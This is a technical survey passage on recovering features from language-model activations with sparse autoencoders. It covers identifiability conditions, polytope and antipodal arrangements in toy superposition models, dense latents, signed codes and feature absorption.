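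The tetrahedron's four atoms have pairwise cosines of −1/3 and sum to zero, so they are linearly dependent at q = 1. Squaring the cosines gives 1/9, and the resulting Gram matrix has a smallest eigenvalue of 8/9. At order 5, this very regular arrangement is therefore almost as good as an orthogonal one.

The two children and their sum are a simple model of a hierarchy, in which a general feature points midway between two specific ones. The parent, (c₁ + c₂)/√2, is a linear combination of its children, but its tensor square is not a linear combination of theirs, because it contains the cross terms c₁ ⊗ c₂ and c₂ ⊗ c₁. The Gram matrix at q = 2 has entries of 0.5 between the parent and each child, and its smallest eigenvalue is 1 − 1/√2, or 0.29. With k orthogonal children, the smallest eigenvalue is 1 − 1/√k. For ten children this is 0.68, and s₂, its square root, is 0.83.

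These successes at q = 2 do not carry over to order 4. Three directions in a plane and their weights make six unknowns, but a symmetric tensor of order l in a plane has only l + 1 distinct entries, so order 5 gives six numbers and order 4 gives only five. For the triangle with equal weights, the sum of the fourth powers of the projections is 9/8 in every direction, so the order-4 tensor is the same however the triangle is rotated. FOOBI must therefore fail on the triangle, which violates the condition on pairs.

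A Gaussian coefficient causes a similar problem. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, consider the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which before normalisation are two children and their parent. A column with a Gaussian coefficient appears only in the covariance, and the squares of these three columns span all symmetric 2 × 2 matrices. If the parent's coefficient is Gaussian, (1, 2) can therefore replace (1, 1) without changing the distribution of the data, after a suitable change in the coefficients. Wang and Seigal prove that with one Gaussian coefficient and no parallel columns, the dictionary is identifiable exactly when the span of the columns' squares contains no square of a new direction. The result matters mainly for features that are active on most inputs.

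### Crowded subspaces

The pentagon fails at q = 2 for a reason that has nothing to do with its regularity. If atoms lie in an s-dimensional subspace, their q-th tensor powers are symmetric tensors over that subspace. The order of the indices makes no difference to an entry of a symmetric tensor, so these tensors form a space of dimension

C(s + q − 1, q),

the number of ways to choose q indices from s with repetition. Any larger number of atoms in the subspace is dependent at q, however they are arranged.

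The limit in a plane is q + 1 atoms, which is 3 at q = 2 and 5 at q = 4. For the same two values of q, the limit is 6 and 15 in a three-dimensional subspace, and 55 and 715 in a ten-dimensional one. The running example's 16,384 atoms are far below the limit for the full space, but those in a small subspace can still exceed that subspace's limit.

Any q + 1 atoms with no two parallel are independent at q, by the lower bound on the Kruskal rank of Khatri–Rao products, and in a plane no more than q + 1 can be. The pentagon's five directions therefore need q = 4 and a tensor of order 9. No algorithm could recover them and their weights from a lower-order tensor alone, because five directions and five weights make ten unknowns and an order-8 tensor in the plane has only nine distinct entries. In 2,304 dimensions an order-9 tensor has about 10³⁰ entries, although someone who already knew the plane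 would need only ten of them.

Even within the limit, the margin in a plane shrinks quickly. For a regular polygon with an odd number N of vertices, the smallest q that gives independence is N − 1, and the smallest eigenvalue there is N/2^(N−1). With 21 vertices, the argument requires a tensor of order 41, and the smallest singular value is 0.0045. For a regular polygon with an even number of vertices, independence fails at every order because the polygon contains antipodal pairs.

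Placing the atoms at random in the subspace does not make recovery much easier. *The More, the Merrier* (Anderson, Belkin and colleagues, 2013) proves that k² random unit vectors in a fixed low dimension contain, with high probability, two disjoint subsets that produce almost the same data when used as dictionaries with independent Poisson coefficients and Gaussian noise. The two data distributions are exponentially close, so telling them apart can take exponentially many samples, whatever the algorithm. For a related problem, mixtures of Gaussians centred on random points in n dimensions, the paper bounds the distance between two such mixtures by exp(−C(k/log k)^(1/n)). The exponent grows like the square root of k/log k in a plane but hardly grows at all in 2,304 dimensions. The bound therefore does not imply that exponentially many samples are needed in 2,304 dimensions, an effect the paper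 calls a "blessing of dimensionality".

A dictionary can also fail at q = 2 while staying within every counting limit. An exercise by Vijayaraghavan uses two orthonormal bases of the same space. The matrices uᵢuᵢᵀ sum to the identity for each basis, so subtracting one sum from the other gives a linear dependence among these matrices. In four dimensions, the two bases in the table have eight atoms in total, below the limit of ten. In 1,024 dimensions, there are two such bases with cosines of only ±1/32 between them, and s₂ is still exactly 0, so low coherence does not prevent this failure at order 5. At q = 3, the same two bases have a smallest singular value above 0.999, so a tensor of order 7 separates them easily.

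The Gram test is also more useful than a condition on every subset of atoms. Bhaskara, Charikar and Vijayaraghavan used a condition of this kind, based on the robust Kruskal rank, to prove a noise-tolerant version of Kruskal's uniqueness theorem in *Uniqueness of Tensor Decompositions with Applications to Polynomial Identifiability* (2013). The condition is too strict at Kruskal's limit on the number of atoms. *The smoothed complexity of Frank-Wolfe methods via conditioning of random matrices* (2020) points out that, at that limit, the noise-tolerant theorem gives a polynomial error bound for at most an exponentially small fraction of Gaussian random matrices. The Gram test needs only the full set of tensor powers to be far from dependence.

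### What a random shift restores

In 2,304 dimensions, independent random shifts are almost orthogonal to one another and to any small group of atoms. After a shift of size ρ, the atoms have length √(1 + ρ²). Rescaling them to length one divides the cosine between any two by about 1 + ρ². If λ was the smallest eigenvalue of G_q for the group, the new one is approximately

1 − (1 − λ)/(1 + ρ²)^q.

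For a dependent group, λ = 0, and for small ρ the smallest singular value becomes about ρ√q. With q = 2, this value rises from 0 to about 0.14 at ρ = 0.1, and to 0.014 at ρ = 0.01, for the antipodal pair, the pentagon and the two bases in four dimensions. It barely changes for the arrangements that had already passed. For the parent and its two children, it goes from 0.54 to 0.55 at ρ = 0.1.

The pentagon recovers because the shift moves its atoms out of their plane. If the shift stayed within the plane, there would still be five atoms in a space that fits only three, and s₂ would stay at 0.

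The dependence on ρ is worse for very large groups. Take m copies of one atom d and give each its own shift gᵢ. The square of a shifted copy is

d ⊗ d + (d ⊗ gᵢ + gᵢ ⊗ d) + gᵢ ⊗ gᵢ.

The bracketed terms, which have size ρ, span an n-dimensional space together with d ⊗ d, so they can separate at most n copies. With more than n copies, some combinations cancel every term except the last, which has size ρ². The smallest singular value then falls from order ρ to order ρ², or from about 0.1 to about 0.01 at ρ = 0.1. The smoothed theorems contain the factor ρ^q because of this kind of extreme crowding.

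Those theorems also contain powers of n, and much of that loss seems to come from the proofs. For tensor products whose slots receive separate shifts, Hu and Paouris prove a bound of order ρ^q/m, up to logarithms, which does not depend on n. With every constant set to 1 and a failure probability of one half, it gives about 10⁻⁹ for the running example, compared with the 10⁻¹¹ of Bhaskara, Chen and colleagues. But the failure probability shrinks only about as fast as the margin, so this is the weaker kind of guarantee.

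### Opposite pairs and non-negative codes

If a dictionary contains both d and −d, with coefficients z₁ and z₂, their joint contribution to an activation is (z₁ − z₂)d. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, merges such parallel columns into one before proving uniqueness. After the merge, if the coefficients are independent and non-Gaussian, the data determine the dictionary up to order and scale, even with added Gaussian noise. Parallel columns are thus the only arrangement that prevents identification in principle, while crowded subspaces only increase the resources needed, sometimes exponentially.

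With signed codes, merging two opposite directions into one atom loses nothing of interest, since the atom can represent both by taking a positive or negative coefficient. An SAE's codes are non-negative, so it needs two latents to cover both directions, and these may represent very different properties of a text. Recovery then depends on whether the two features are ever active together.

If the features with directions d and −d are never active together, positive values of the merged coefficient z₁ − z₂ belong to d and negative values to −d, so recovering the axis is enough to recover both features and their codes. Mutual exclusion makes z₁ and z₂ dependent, but the uniqueness theorem now requires only that z₁ − z₂ be independent of the other coefficients. An antipodal pair of mutually exclusive features therefore fails the Gram test but does not prevent recovery.

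If two features have opposite directions and can both be active at once, the coefficients (2, 1) and (1, 0) give the same activation, and the distribution of the data may not reveal whether the features are ever active together. For example, let the coefficients z₁ and z₂ be independent exponential variables with mean 1. Their difference has a Laplace distribution, with two symmetric exponential tails. Now suppose instead that a fair coin toss chooses one feature on each input, which gets an exponential coefficient with mean 1 while the other gets zero. The difference has the same distribution, even though the features are always active together in the first case and never in the second.

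In both examples, the merged coefficient is symmetric around zero, so its odd cumulants vanish and the axis disappears from an order-5 tensor. Its fourth cumulant does not vanish, so an order-4 method can find a balanced opposite pair that an order-5 method misses.

### A badly placed dictionary and no dictionary

Triangles, tetrahedra and simple hierarchies pass the test at order 5 without any shift, so much of the most visible structure does not break the recovery argument. Parallel atoms and crowded low-dimensional subspaces do break it, but only because of where the atoms lie. A true dictionary still exists in these cases, and a shift in enough directions moves its atoms to better positions. A shift cannot help if no finite dictionary generated the data.

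Suppose that x is spread uniformly over a circle, and that x = Dz for finitely many independent coefficients. If all the coefficients but one are fixed, x moves along a straight line as that one varies. A line meets the circle in at most two points, so each coefficient can take at most two values. Finitely many such coefficients can produce only finitely many points, but the circle has infinitely many, so no such dictionary exists. The same argument applies to a tilted circle or an ellipse.

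Two perpendicular atoms can reproduce every point of the circle, with coefficients proportional to the cosine and sine of the angle. These coefficients are dependent and almost never zero, and any rotation of the pair works equally well. An SAE could instead spread N atoms around the circle and activate one at a time. On a circle of radius one, the largest error is then sin(π/N), or 0.31 for ten atoms and 0.16 for twenty. Adding atoms improves the fit but never makes it exact. Rotating the whole set makes the fit no worse, so two training runs could return different atoms without either being wrong. The Gram test would still give a number for each run, but it would measure only how closely the SAE had spaced its atoms.

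Seven equally spaced directions in a plane, activated one at a time, form a genuine dictionary. Their tensor powers become independent at q = 6, with a smallest singular value of 0.33. Yet with equal probabilities and coefficients of 1, the seven points have exactly the same moments as the full circle up to order 6. At order 4, both also match three equally spaced points at any rotation, so a decomposition into three atoms would fit the circle's fourth moments perfectly. Low-order tensors therefore cannot show whether a finite dictionary exists. Checking the data for points between the seven directions would distinguish the two cases, since only the full circle contains them.

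## Polytope arrangements in toy models and what remains of them in high dimensions

Elhage and colleagues found four of the small arrangements in the earlier table (the antipodal pair, triangle, tetrahedron and pentagon) in small networks trained on artificial data. If language models arranged their features the same way, the recovery argument would often fail, because the pentagon fails the Gram test at order 5 and the antipodal pair fails it at every order.

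### The toy model

The network compresses a sparse code into a smaller space and tries to rebuild it. Its input is a code z with m entries, one per feature. Each entry is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the other entries. The network computes the activation x = Dz in n dimensions, with n smaller than m, and then the reconstruction

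ẑ = ReLU(Dᵀx + b).

The same matrix D serves as encoder and decoder, and its columns are the atoms. Training chooses D and the bias b to minimise the average of

Σ Iᵢ(zᵢ − ẑᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The researchers choose the features themselves, so they can read the true dictionary off the weights, which nobody can do in a language model. The atoms need not have length one, and the network can drop a feature by shrinking its atom to zero.

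The network gains nothing by representing more than n features without the ReLU, but with it, the number of features represented and their arrangement depend on sparsity. In one experiment, five features of unequal importance shared two dimensions. When the inputs contained no zeros, the network represented the two most important features with perpendicular atoms and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it represented four features as two antipodal pairs, and at 90 per cent it arranged all five as a pentagon.

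### Why a ReLU makes opposite directions cheap

If features are rare, most non-zero inputs have a single active feature. When only feature i is active, with coefficient 1, the loss is

Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖dᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(dᵢ · dⱼ + bⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all the other features. The sum is the cost of interference. If two atoms have a negative inner product, the ReLU sets the interference between them to zero and it costs nothing. A slightly negative bias does the same for small positive inner products, and the network compensates by making the atoms a little longer. Elhage and colleagues compare the resulting optimisation to the Thomson problem in chemistry, which asks how mutually repelling charges spread out over a sphere.

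A network that represents two equally important features in one dimension, with atoms 1 and −1 and no bias, exactly reconstructs every input with at most one active feature. If both are active, with coefficients a > b, it outputs a − b and 0, so each output is wrong by b. When each feature is active with probability p, the average loss is p²/3. Dropping one feature and always outputting its average value would give a loss of p/3 − p²/4. The antipodal pair has the lower loss whenever p is below 4/7, and at p = 0.05 its loss is about 19 times smaller.

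At most 2n directions fit into n dimensions without any two having a positive cosine, and n mutually perpendicular antipodal pairs reach that limit. A network that represents more than 2n features in n dimensions must therefore have positive interference between some of them.

### Feature dimensionality and its plateaus

To measure how much of the space each feature occupies, Elhage and colleagues define its feature dimensionality as

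dimᵢ = ‖dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (d̂ᵢ · dⱼ)²,

where d̂ᵢ is dᵢ rescaled to length one and the sum includes i itself. For unit atoms this is one divided by the sum of the atom's squared cosines with every atom. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and each member of an isolated antipodal pair scores 1/2.

"Toy Models of Superposition" describes networks trained with 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions at a range of sparsities. The average number of dimensions per feature levelled off at 1 and at 1/2. The values for individual features clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a shape. One of these shapes, the square antiprism, is roughly a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees.

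| Shape | Atoms | Dimensions | Feature dimensionality | Largest cosine between two atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | −0.33 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | −0.5 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.31 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | about 0.3 |

The first three shapes have no positive cosines, so they cause no loss when one feature is active. The other two need a negative bias.

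Larger arrangements combine these shapes in mutually perpendicular subspaces, a construction geometers call a tegum product. For example, five features in three dimensions can form a triangle in a plane and an antipodal pair perpendicular to it. Each feature in the triangle then has a dimensionality of 2/3 and each feature in the pair has 1/2, whereas dividing the space evenly would give every feature 3/5. Features in different groups don't interfere with each other, but a single antipodal pair still makes the whole dictionary fail the Gram test.

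The fractions alone do not identify the shapes, because any m unit atoms spread evenly over n dimensions score n/m. In four dimensions, the two orthonormal bases from the earlier table and four antipodal pairs both score 1/2, but a tensor of order 7 can recover the bases, while no tensor can separate the antipodal pairs. Elhage and colleagues identified the shapes by plotting which atoms overlap. In a comment published with the paper, Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reported reproducing similar plots of feature dimensionality. In another comment, Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research noted that the conditions under which superposition appears look quite different with other activation functions.

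Unequal features distort the shapes. When one of five features in a plane becomes rarer, the pentagon stretches. Once that feature is about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network stops representing it and arranges the remaining four as two antipodal pairs. Gradient descent often missed the best arrangement in two dimensions, so the researchers fitted each network several times and kept the fit with the lowest loss.

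The arrangement also depends on which features occur together. The networks tend to give co-occurring features perpendicular atoms, or neighbouring ones if space is short. They tend to give mutually exclusive features opposite atoms, and antipodal pairs of this kind are harmless.

Elhage and colleagues say the geometry seems "too elegant to be true". They expect superposition to carry over to real models but are much less certain that the geometry will.

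### A replication and a diffuse arrangement

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated part of this work with three random seeds in each of 28 settings. The networks had 20 dimensions and 20, 40, 80 or 160 equally important features, at seven levels of sparsity. With 20 features, each can have its own dimension, but at 99 per cent sparsity 82 per cent of them at first seemed to share dimensions. Increasing the training from 1,500 to 8,000 steps removed the effect. Networks learn rare features slowly, so an undertrained network can appear to use superposition. With 40 or more features, superposition did occur, and at 80 per cent sparsity or higher no feature had a dimension to itself by Bal's measure.

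Bal's formula for that measure has dᵢ where the original has d̂ᵢ, so the two agree only for atoms of length one. With Bal's formula, every feature scores 1 if the network only projects its input onto 20 dimensions, as principal component analysis does. The results accordingly list all 160 features as having their own dimension when the inputs contain no zeros, although at most 20 can. Bal also warns that a feature whose atom has almost no length can score 1, but with the original formula such a feature scores almost 0.

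The correction also changes Bal's most interesting result, which comes from 160 features at 99 per cent sparsity. The reconstruction was good and the atoms had an average squared length of 1.40, even though every feature had a dimensionality of about 0.08, low enough to suggest that the network had dropped them all. Bal calls this diffuse sharing, because each feature overlaps slightly with many others. Multiplying 0.08 by the average squared length gives the original measure, about 0.11. Dividing the 20 dimensions evenly among the features would give 20/160 = 0.125, and 160 random vectors of equal length would give 0.11.

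The diffuse networks are therefore as crowded as random ones, though their atoms may not be in random positions. They have eight features per dimension, close to the running example's seven atoms per dimension. Bal did not examine polytopes of three to eight atoms, so the replication supports superposition and antipodal pairs but provides little evidence about the other plateaus.

### What an SAE does with antipodal pairs

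Bal also trained SAEs on the activations of a toy network, where their latents can be compared with the true features. The network had 32 features in eight dimensions at 95 per cent sparsity, with each feature 10 per cent less important than the one before, and it represented only the 22 most important. Each SAE had 128 latents, and a feature counted as recovered if some latent's decoder atom had an absolute cosine of at least 0.9 with it. A TopK SAE with k = 4 recovered all 22 features with each of three seeds, while one with k = 13 recovered 11 per cent of them on average. Only about one represented feature is active at a time, so the larger k makes the SAE spread it over many latents.

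A good match does not show that the latent responds to the feature, so Bal activated each feature alone, on 500 inputs, and recorded whether the matched latent fired. In the degraded SAE (k = 13), 17 of the 22 matched latents never fired, compared with 2 of 22 in the good SAE (k = 4). Setting such a latent to zero has no effect on the output, so Bal calls it causally inert.

The abstract presents the 17 as 77 per cent of the features that pass the recovery criterion. But with 11 per cent recovery, only two or three of the 22 features should pass, so most of the 17 were the best of a set of poor matches. Bal later repeated the audit with fully deterministic code. The good SAE again had 2 inert matches among 22 recovered features, while the degraded one now recovered 18 features, 3 of them inert. Bal attributes the change to training that ended at different weights. The increase from about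 two recovered features to 18 is far larger than the spread across the original seeds, so neither count is a reliable estimate for SAEs of this kind.

The two inert features in the good SAE are inert because each points almost exactly opposite another feature and matches the same latent. The pairs are features 8 and 1, with a cosine of −0.9998, and features 5 and 0, with a cosine of −0.9999. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so in each pair the latent fired every time for the feature it pointed towards and never for the other. Forcing a negative activation raised the output for that other feature by 200 to 300 times as much as it moved the outputs for the remaining features. In the repeated audit, antipodal pairs accounted for every inert feature in both SAEs.

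Bal concludes that the SAE learned one latent per axis and that better training cannot remove the failure. The evidence for this is weaker than for the rest, because the audit checks only each feature's best match by absolute cosine. Since absolute cosine ignores sign, the matching would have missed a separate latent for feature 8 if it was aligned slightly less closely than the latent pointing the opposite way. Features 2 and 4 are also nearly opposite, and both of their matched latents fired in the good SAE, so that SAE could represent both ends of an axis. The failure may therefore lie in the matching.

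In the toy network, the pairs stayed nearly antipodal even though their features differed in importance. Cosines of −0.9998 and −0.9999 give s₂ values of 0.020 and 0.014, about what random shifts of size 0.014 and 0.010 would produce in exactly antipodal pairs. If training acts as a source of random perturbation, it added very little here.

Bal also applied the audit to a published SAE for GPT-2 small. Because the model's true features are unknown, Bal estimated a direction for each of 83 concepts from the difference between average activations on eight prompts with the concept and eight without. At a lower threshold of 0.5, seven concepts had a matching latent, and one of the seven latents was inert. One inert latent in seven is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 to 58 per cent. A single latent was the closest match for eight unrelated concepts, including astronomy, cryptography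 and law. That latent may combine several features, or the estimated directions may share a component that comes from how the prompts were written.

### When correlated features form circles and clusters

The toy network's features are mostly independent, unlike words in a text. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) trains the same kind of network on correlated features and points out that interference can then be useful. If December and Christmas often appear together, a positive inner product between their atoms lets one help reconstruct the other.

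In their simplest experiment, 12 features had correlations that followed a circle, so that each tended to be active together with its neighbours. A network without a ReLU arranged the atoms according to the main components of the data, which preserved the circle. With a ReLU, the result depended on the number of dimensions:

- With fewer than six dimensions, the atoms formed a circle, as they did without the ReLU.
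- With six to ten dimensions, they formed antipodal pairs.
- With 12 dimensions, they were perpendicular.

Twelve atoms need at least six dimensions for no pair to have a positive cosine. This means the network changed its arrangement at the point where the ReLU could remove all pairwise interference.

In a more realistic test, Prieto and colleagues recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of Wikipedia text, and trained networks to compress these records. With 200 dimensions, the atoms formed clusters of related words, such as verbs, names and sports terms. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Suppressing interference with a ReLU requires atoms of roughly unit length, so their total squared length is about the number of represented features. A projection onto the first n principal components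 of the data has a total squared length of only n. Weight decay, which developers commonly use when training language models, therefore favours arrangements that follow the correlations.

In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the atoms for the twelve months formed a circle when projected onto their two main components, with Christmas and summer near the months they accompany. The circle is most likely a two-dimensional view of atoms that extend in many other directions and are close to linearly independent. Prieto and colleagues found that a purely linear decoder could recover the months with an R² of 0.98. If the atoms lay in a plane, the decoder would have only two numbers from which to reconstruct twelve variables, and the months are not correlated enough for that to work. The distinction matters because twelve atoms evenly spaced around a circle in a plane would fail the Gram test at every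 order.

The two mechanisms can also coexist. In the 800-dimensional network, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others required a nonlinear one. As the number of dimensions grew, the months became nearly perpendicular while the Roman numerals still formed an ordered curve. Describing the geometry only as polytopes or only as clusters would be wrong even for this small model.

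Prieto and colleagues also found circles in networks trained on modular addition, where no pair of numbers occurs together more often than any other, so correlations do not explain every circle. These networks represent the sine and cosine of an angle because their computation requires them.

### Random directions and the best possible packing

A language model has thousands of dimensions, and random directions in such a space are already almost perpendicular. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, argue from this that placing feature directions carefully gains a model almost nothing. Their benchmark tests SAEs on artificial activations with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. They measure crowding as each atom's largest absolute cosine with any other atom, averaged over all atoms.

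For random directions they can calculate this average exactly. The squared cosine of two random unit vectors in n dimensions has a Beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (n − 1)/2. If F is its cumulative distribution function, then an atom's cosines with the m − 1 others all stay below c with probability

F(c²)^(m−1).

Integrating gives an average of 0.15 for the benchmark. The paper's shorthand, √(ln m / n), gives 0.11, while √(2 ln m / n) gives a closer 0.16. The average falls as n grows and rises very slowly with m, so even 10¹³ random directions have an average below 0.1 once n reaches 6,000. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add that the best possible packing achieves essentially the same value as long as m is far below 2ⁿ.

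That last claim needs qualifying, because *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) uses a construction that keeps every cosine among n^q atoms below a constant divided by √n, for fixed q. Random directions exceed this by a factor that grows like √(log n). The difference can be noticeable at realistic sizes. A classical construction from coding theory extends the earlier pair of orthonormal bases in 1,024 dimensions, with cosines of ±1/32 between them, to a family of up to 513 such bases. Sixteen of these bases contain 16,384 atoms with a largest cosine of 0.031, about a quarter of the random average.

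This packing is excellent but far from generic position, because any two of the bases together are dependent at q = 2. The table compares it with two other dictionaries of the same size.

| 16,384 atoms in 1,024 dimensions | Average largest cosine | Feature dimensionality | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 0.13 | 0.059 | about 0.8 |
| Sixteen orthonormal bases | 0.031 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Random directions, with 1 per cent of atoms in antipodal pairs | 0.14 | 0.059 | 0 |

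Neither measure of crowding predicts the result of the Gram test. The third dictionary is more worrying in practice, because its 82 antipodal pairs barely change an average over all atoms.

Coherence would reveal small polytopes immediately, and it also provides a partial guarantee. If every cosine is at most μ, any set of up to 1/μ² atoms is independent at q = 2, because the off-diagonal squared cosines in each row of its Gram matrix sum to less than one. For random directions in the running example, μ is about 0.12, so any set of up to about 68 atoms is independent at this order. A coherence that low would rule out antipodal pairs, pentagons, square antiprisms and every other small polytope that fails the test at order 5. Larger dependent sets, such as the pairs of bases, would remain possible.

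All of this concerns what a model could do. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not measure the directions in a language model, and they say they do not know how much superposition real models have. Their benchmark also includes no feature geometry beyond random overlap.

### How far the polytopes extrapolate

Polytopes form in the toy networks because a precise arrangement avoids positive interference between neighbouring atoms, which is large in two or three dimensions. With random atoms in the running example, a single active feature with coefficient 1 produces a reading of at most about 0.12 along any other atom, which a small negative bias can remove. With 50 active features, the combined interference has a typical size of √(50/2,304), or 0.15, and is equally likely to be positive or negative. Rearranging the atoms into antipodal pairs would not reduce it. The benefit of regular arrangements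 should therefore be small in a large model, and Bal's diffuse networks suggest that it already shrinks in 20 dimensions when features are numerous and rare enough.

The shapes also depend on the ReLU and on non-negative coefficients. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner analysed a version of the toy model in which the coefficients are symmetric around zero and an odd power, such as the cube, replaces the ReLU. Negative interference then increases the loss as much as positive interference does. They prove that for very rare features, their low-cosine packing, in which no two atoms are opposite, achieves the best possible order of improvement in the loss. With the cube, this improvement is larger than that of perpendicular atoms by a factor of order n².

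Plateaus at 2/5 or 3/8 in a 30-dimensional network are thus poor evidence that a language model contains pentagons or square antiprisms. Antipodal pairs are more plausible, because mutual exclusion between features independently favors them. They persisted in Bal's network when features had unequal importance, and among the correlated features of Prieto and colleagues until the network had almost as many dimensions as features. Measurement is needed to determine whether trained language models contain them, but the average overlap between atoms is the wrong quantity to use.

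## Opposite pairs, splitting and hierarchy in learned dictionaries

SAEs trained on language models learn antipodal pairs, mostly among the latents that fire most often. They also learn families of overlapping atoms, because a larger SAE replaces some broad latents with narrower ones. Either pattern could come from the model's own features or from the way researchers train SAEs. The source matters because the recovery theorems are about the true dictionary, and an SAE provides only a learned one.

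### Antipodal pairs among dense latents

Researchers train SAEs to produce latents that rarely fire, yet some latents fire on 10 to 50 per cent of tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10 per cent of tokens. They mainly studied Gemma Scope, a published suite of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B. These SAEs are the same size as the running example, and the one at layer 25, near the end of the model, has about 100 dense latents.

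To find opposite pairs, Sun and colleagues gave each latent an antipodality score:

Aᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ),

where e is a latent's encoder direction and d its decoder atom. The score approaches 1 if some other latent has both directions nearly opposite to those of latent i. Two nearly identical latents would also score 1, but the paper reports no such duplicates. Scores rose with firing rate, and most latents that fired on more than 30 per cent of tokens scored above 0.9. The trend held for GPT-2 as well as Gemma, and for TopK SAEs as well as JumpReLU ones, which set every value below a learned threshold to zero.

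A score above 0.9 means that the two atoms have a cosine between −0.9 and −1. If the encoder and decoder directions are equally opposed, a score of exactly 0.9 corresponds to a cosine of −0.95 and an s₂ of 0.32. A random shift of size 0.23 would give an exactly antipodal pair about the same s₂. We can therefore tell from the scores that the pairs are close to antipodal, but not how close.

The antipodal features in toy networks were sparse, but scores fall as latents become sparser. These measurements are therefore little evidence that language models contain many sparse antipodal pairs. The score could miss some, because a pair scores high only if its encoder directions are also opposite.

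### Removing the dense subspace

Sun and colleagues also tested whether training creates dense latents by itself. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from every activation. A new SAE trained on the remainder learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

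The activations therefore vary along certain directions on a large share of tokens, and this variation is not an artifact of the SAE. The control is imperfect because it matched the number of latents but not the variance removed, and the dense subspace probably holds more variance. More importantly, the test cannot show whether a direction carries one signed variable or two features with opposite directions, because removing the subspace would eliminate either.

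Other results in the paper suggest that some pairs represent a single variable. The combined activation of one pair closely tracks the entropy (uncertainty) of the model's next-token prediction, and removing the pair's direction lowers that entropy. Other dense latents track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or context. These quantities have a value at every token, so there is no reason for them to be sparse.

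In the middle layers, by contrast, the two members of a pair seem to have no fixed meaning. The active member often switches when the topic changes, and steering the model towards one member moves its continuation towards the topic that this member marked earlier in the same text. A language model judging the continuations could rarely match them to examples from other texts. For the pairs with the clearest effects, it rated 53 to 80 per cent of these comparisons unclear, against 2 to 5 per cent with examples from the same text.

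Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy blends of sparse features. They also warn that dense latents may span the right subspace without aligning with the model's own directions. This is the rotation problem again, because sparsity does little to single out one set of axes when several variables are active on most inputs.

### Letting codes be negative

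Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, argue that requiring codes to be non-negative splits a two-sided concept, such as male and female, between two atoms. Their AbsTopK activation function keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values and preserves their signs, so one latent can represent both sides. In their example, a latent is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

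Dorrell writes that dense antipodal pairs disappear under this activation function and credits the finding to Sun and colleagues. But their paper reports antipodality only for JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, and Zhu and colleagues evaluated reconstruction, probing and steering rather than antipodality. Theory predicts the disappearance, but there is little published evidence for it. The practical benefit of signed codes is also unsettled. Zhu and colleagues found that AbsTopK usually reconstructs activations better than TopK, while Nelson and colleagues found the reverse on a language model and a vision model.

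Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, tried another signed design on two language models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. With 16,384 signed latents, the design reconstructed activations about as well as an SAE with 32,768 non-negative ones. This could be because most features come in opposite pairs, but it could also be because the larger SAE wasted much of its capacity. In one setting, 84 per cent of the larger SAE's latents never fired, which left about 5,400 in use.

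A better reason for caution, from the same paper, is that a signed SAE can put unrelated features on the two ends of one axis, so two-sided firing is poor evidence that the model has a two-sided feature. Wieciech and colleagues found that 4 to 77 per cent of signed latents fired often enough on both sides to calibrate each side, depending on the model, the layer output and the dictionary size. But in a blinded audit, the two sides of a latent rarely had meanings that could be named as opposites.

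### A worked hierarchy

Suppose a model represents dogs by a unit vector p and adds a perpendicular unit vector c for labradors. Labradors then give the activation x = p + c, and other dogs give x = p. Two different dictionaries, each with two atoms, reconstruct both activations exactly.

| Atoms | Code for another dog | Code for a labrador | Sum of coefficients for a labrador |
|---|---|---|---|
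| p and c | 1 on p | 1 on p, 1 on c | 2 |
| p and (p + c)/√2 | 1 on p | 1.41 on the merged atom | 1.41 |

The merged atom lowers the sparsity penalty because one latent activates instead of two. The dog latent then no longer fires on labradors, which is called feature absorption. If a larger SAE has a merged atom for every breed, the dog latent is no longer needed and can disappear, which is called feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from a real model, in which three latents for digits, letters and encoded ASCII replaced a single latent for base64 text.

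Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues described absorption in 2024, using the first letters of words. A latent for words starting with S, for instance, may stay silent on the word "short" because a latent for that word has taken over its role. Zhu and colleagues summarise the test in the form that a later benchmark, SAEBench, adopted:

1. Train a linear probe to detect a token's first letter from the activation. Its weights give a reference direction for the letter.
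2. Find the SAE latents that best predict the same letter.
3. Collect the tokens on which the probe succeeds but those latents fail.
4. Count absorption if other latents have a cosine of at least 0.025 with the probe and supply at least 40 per cent of the projection onto it.

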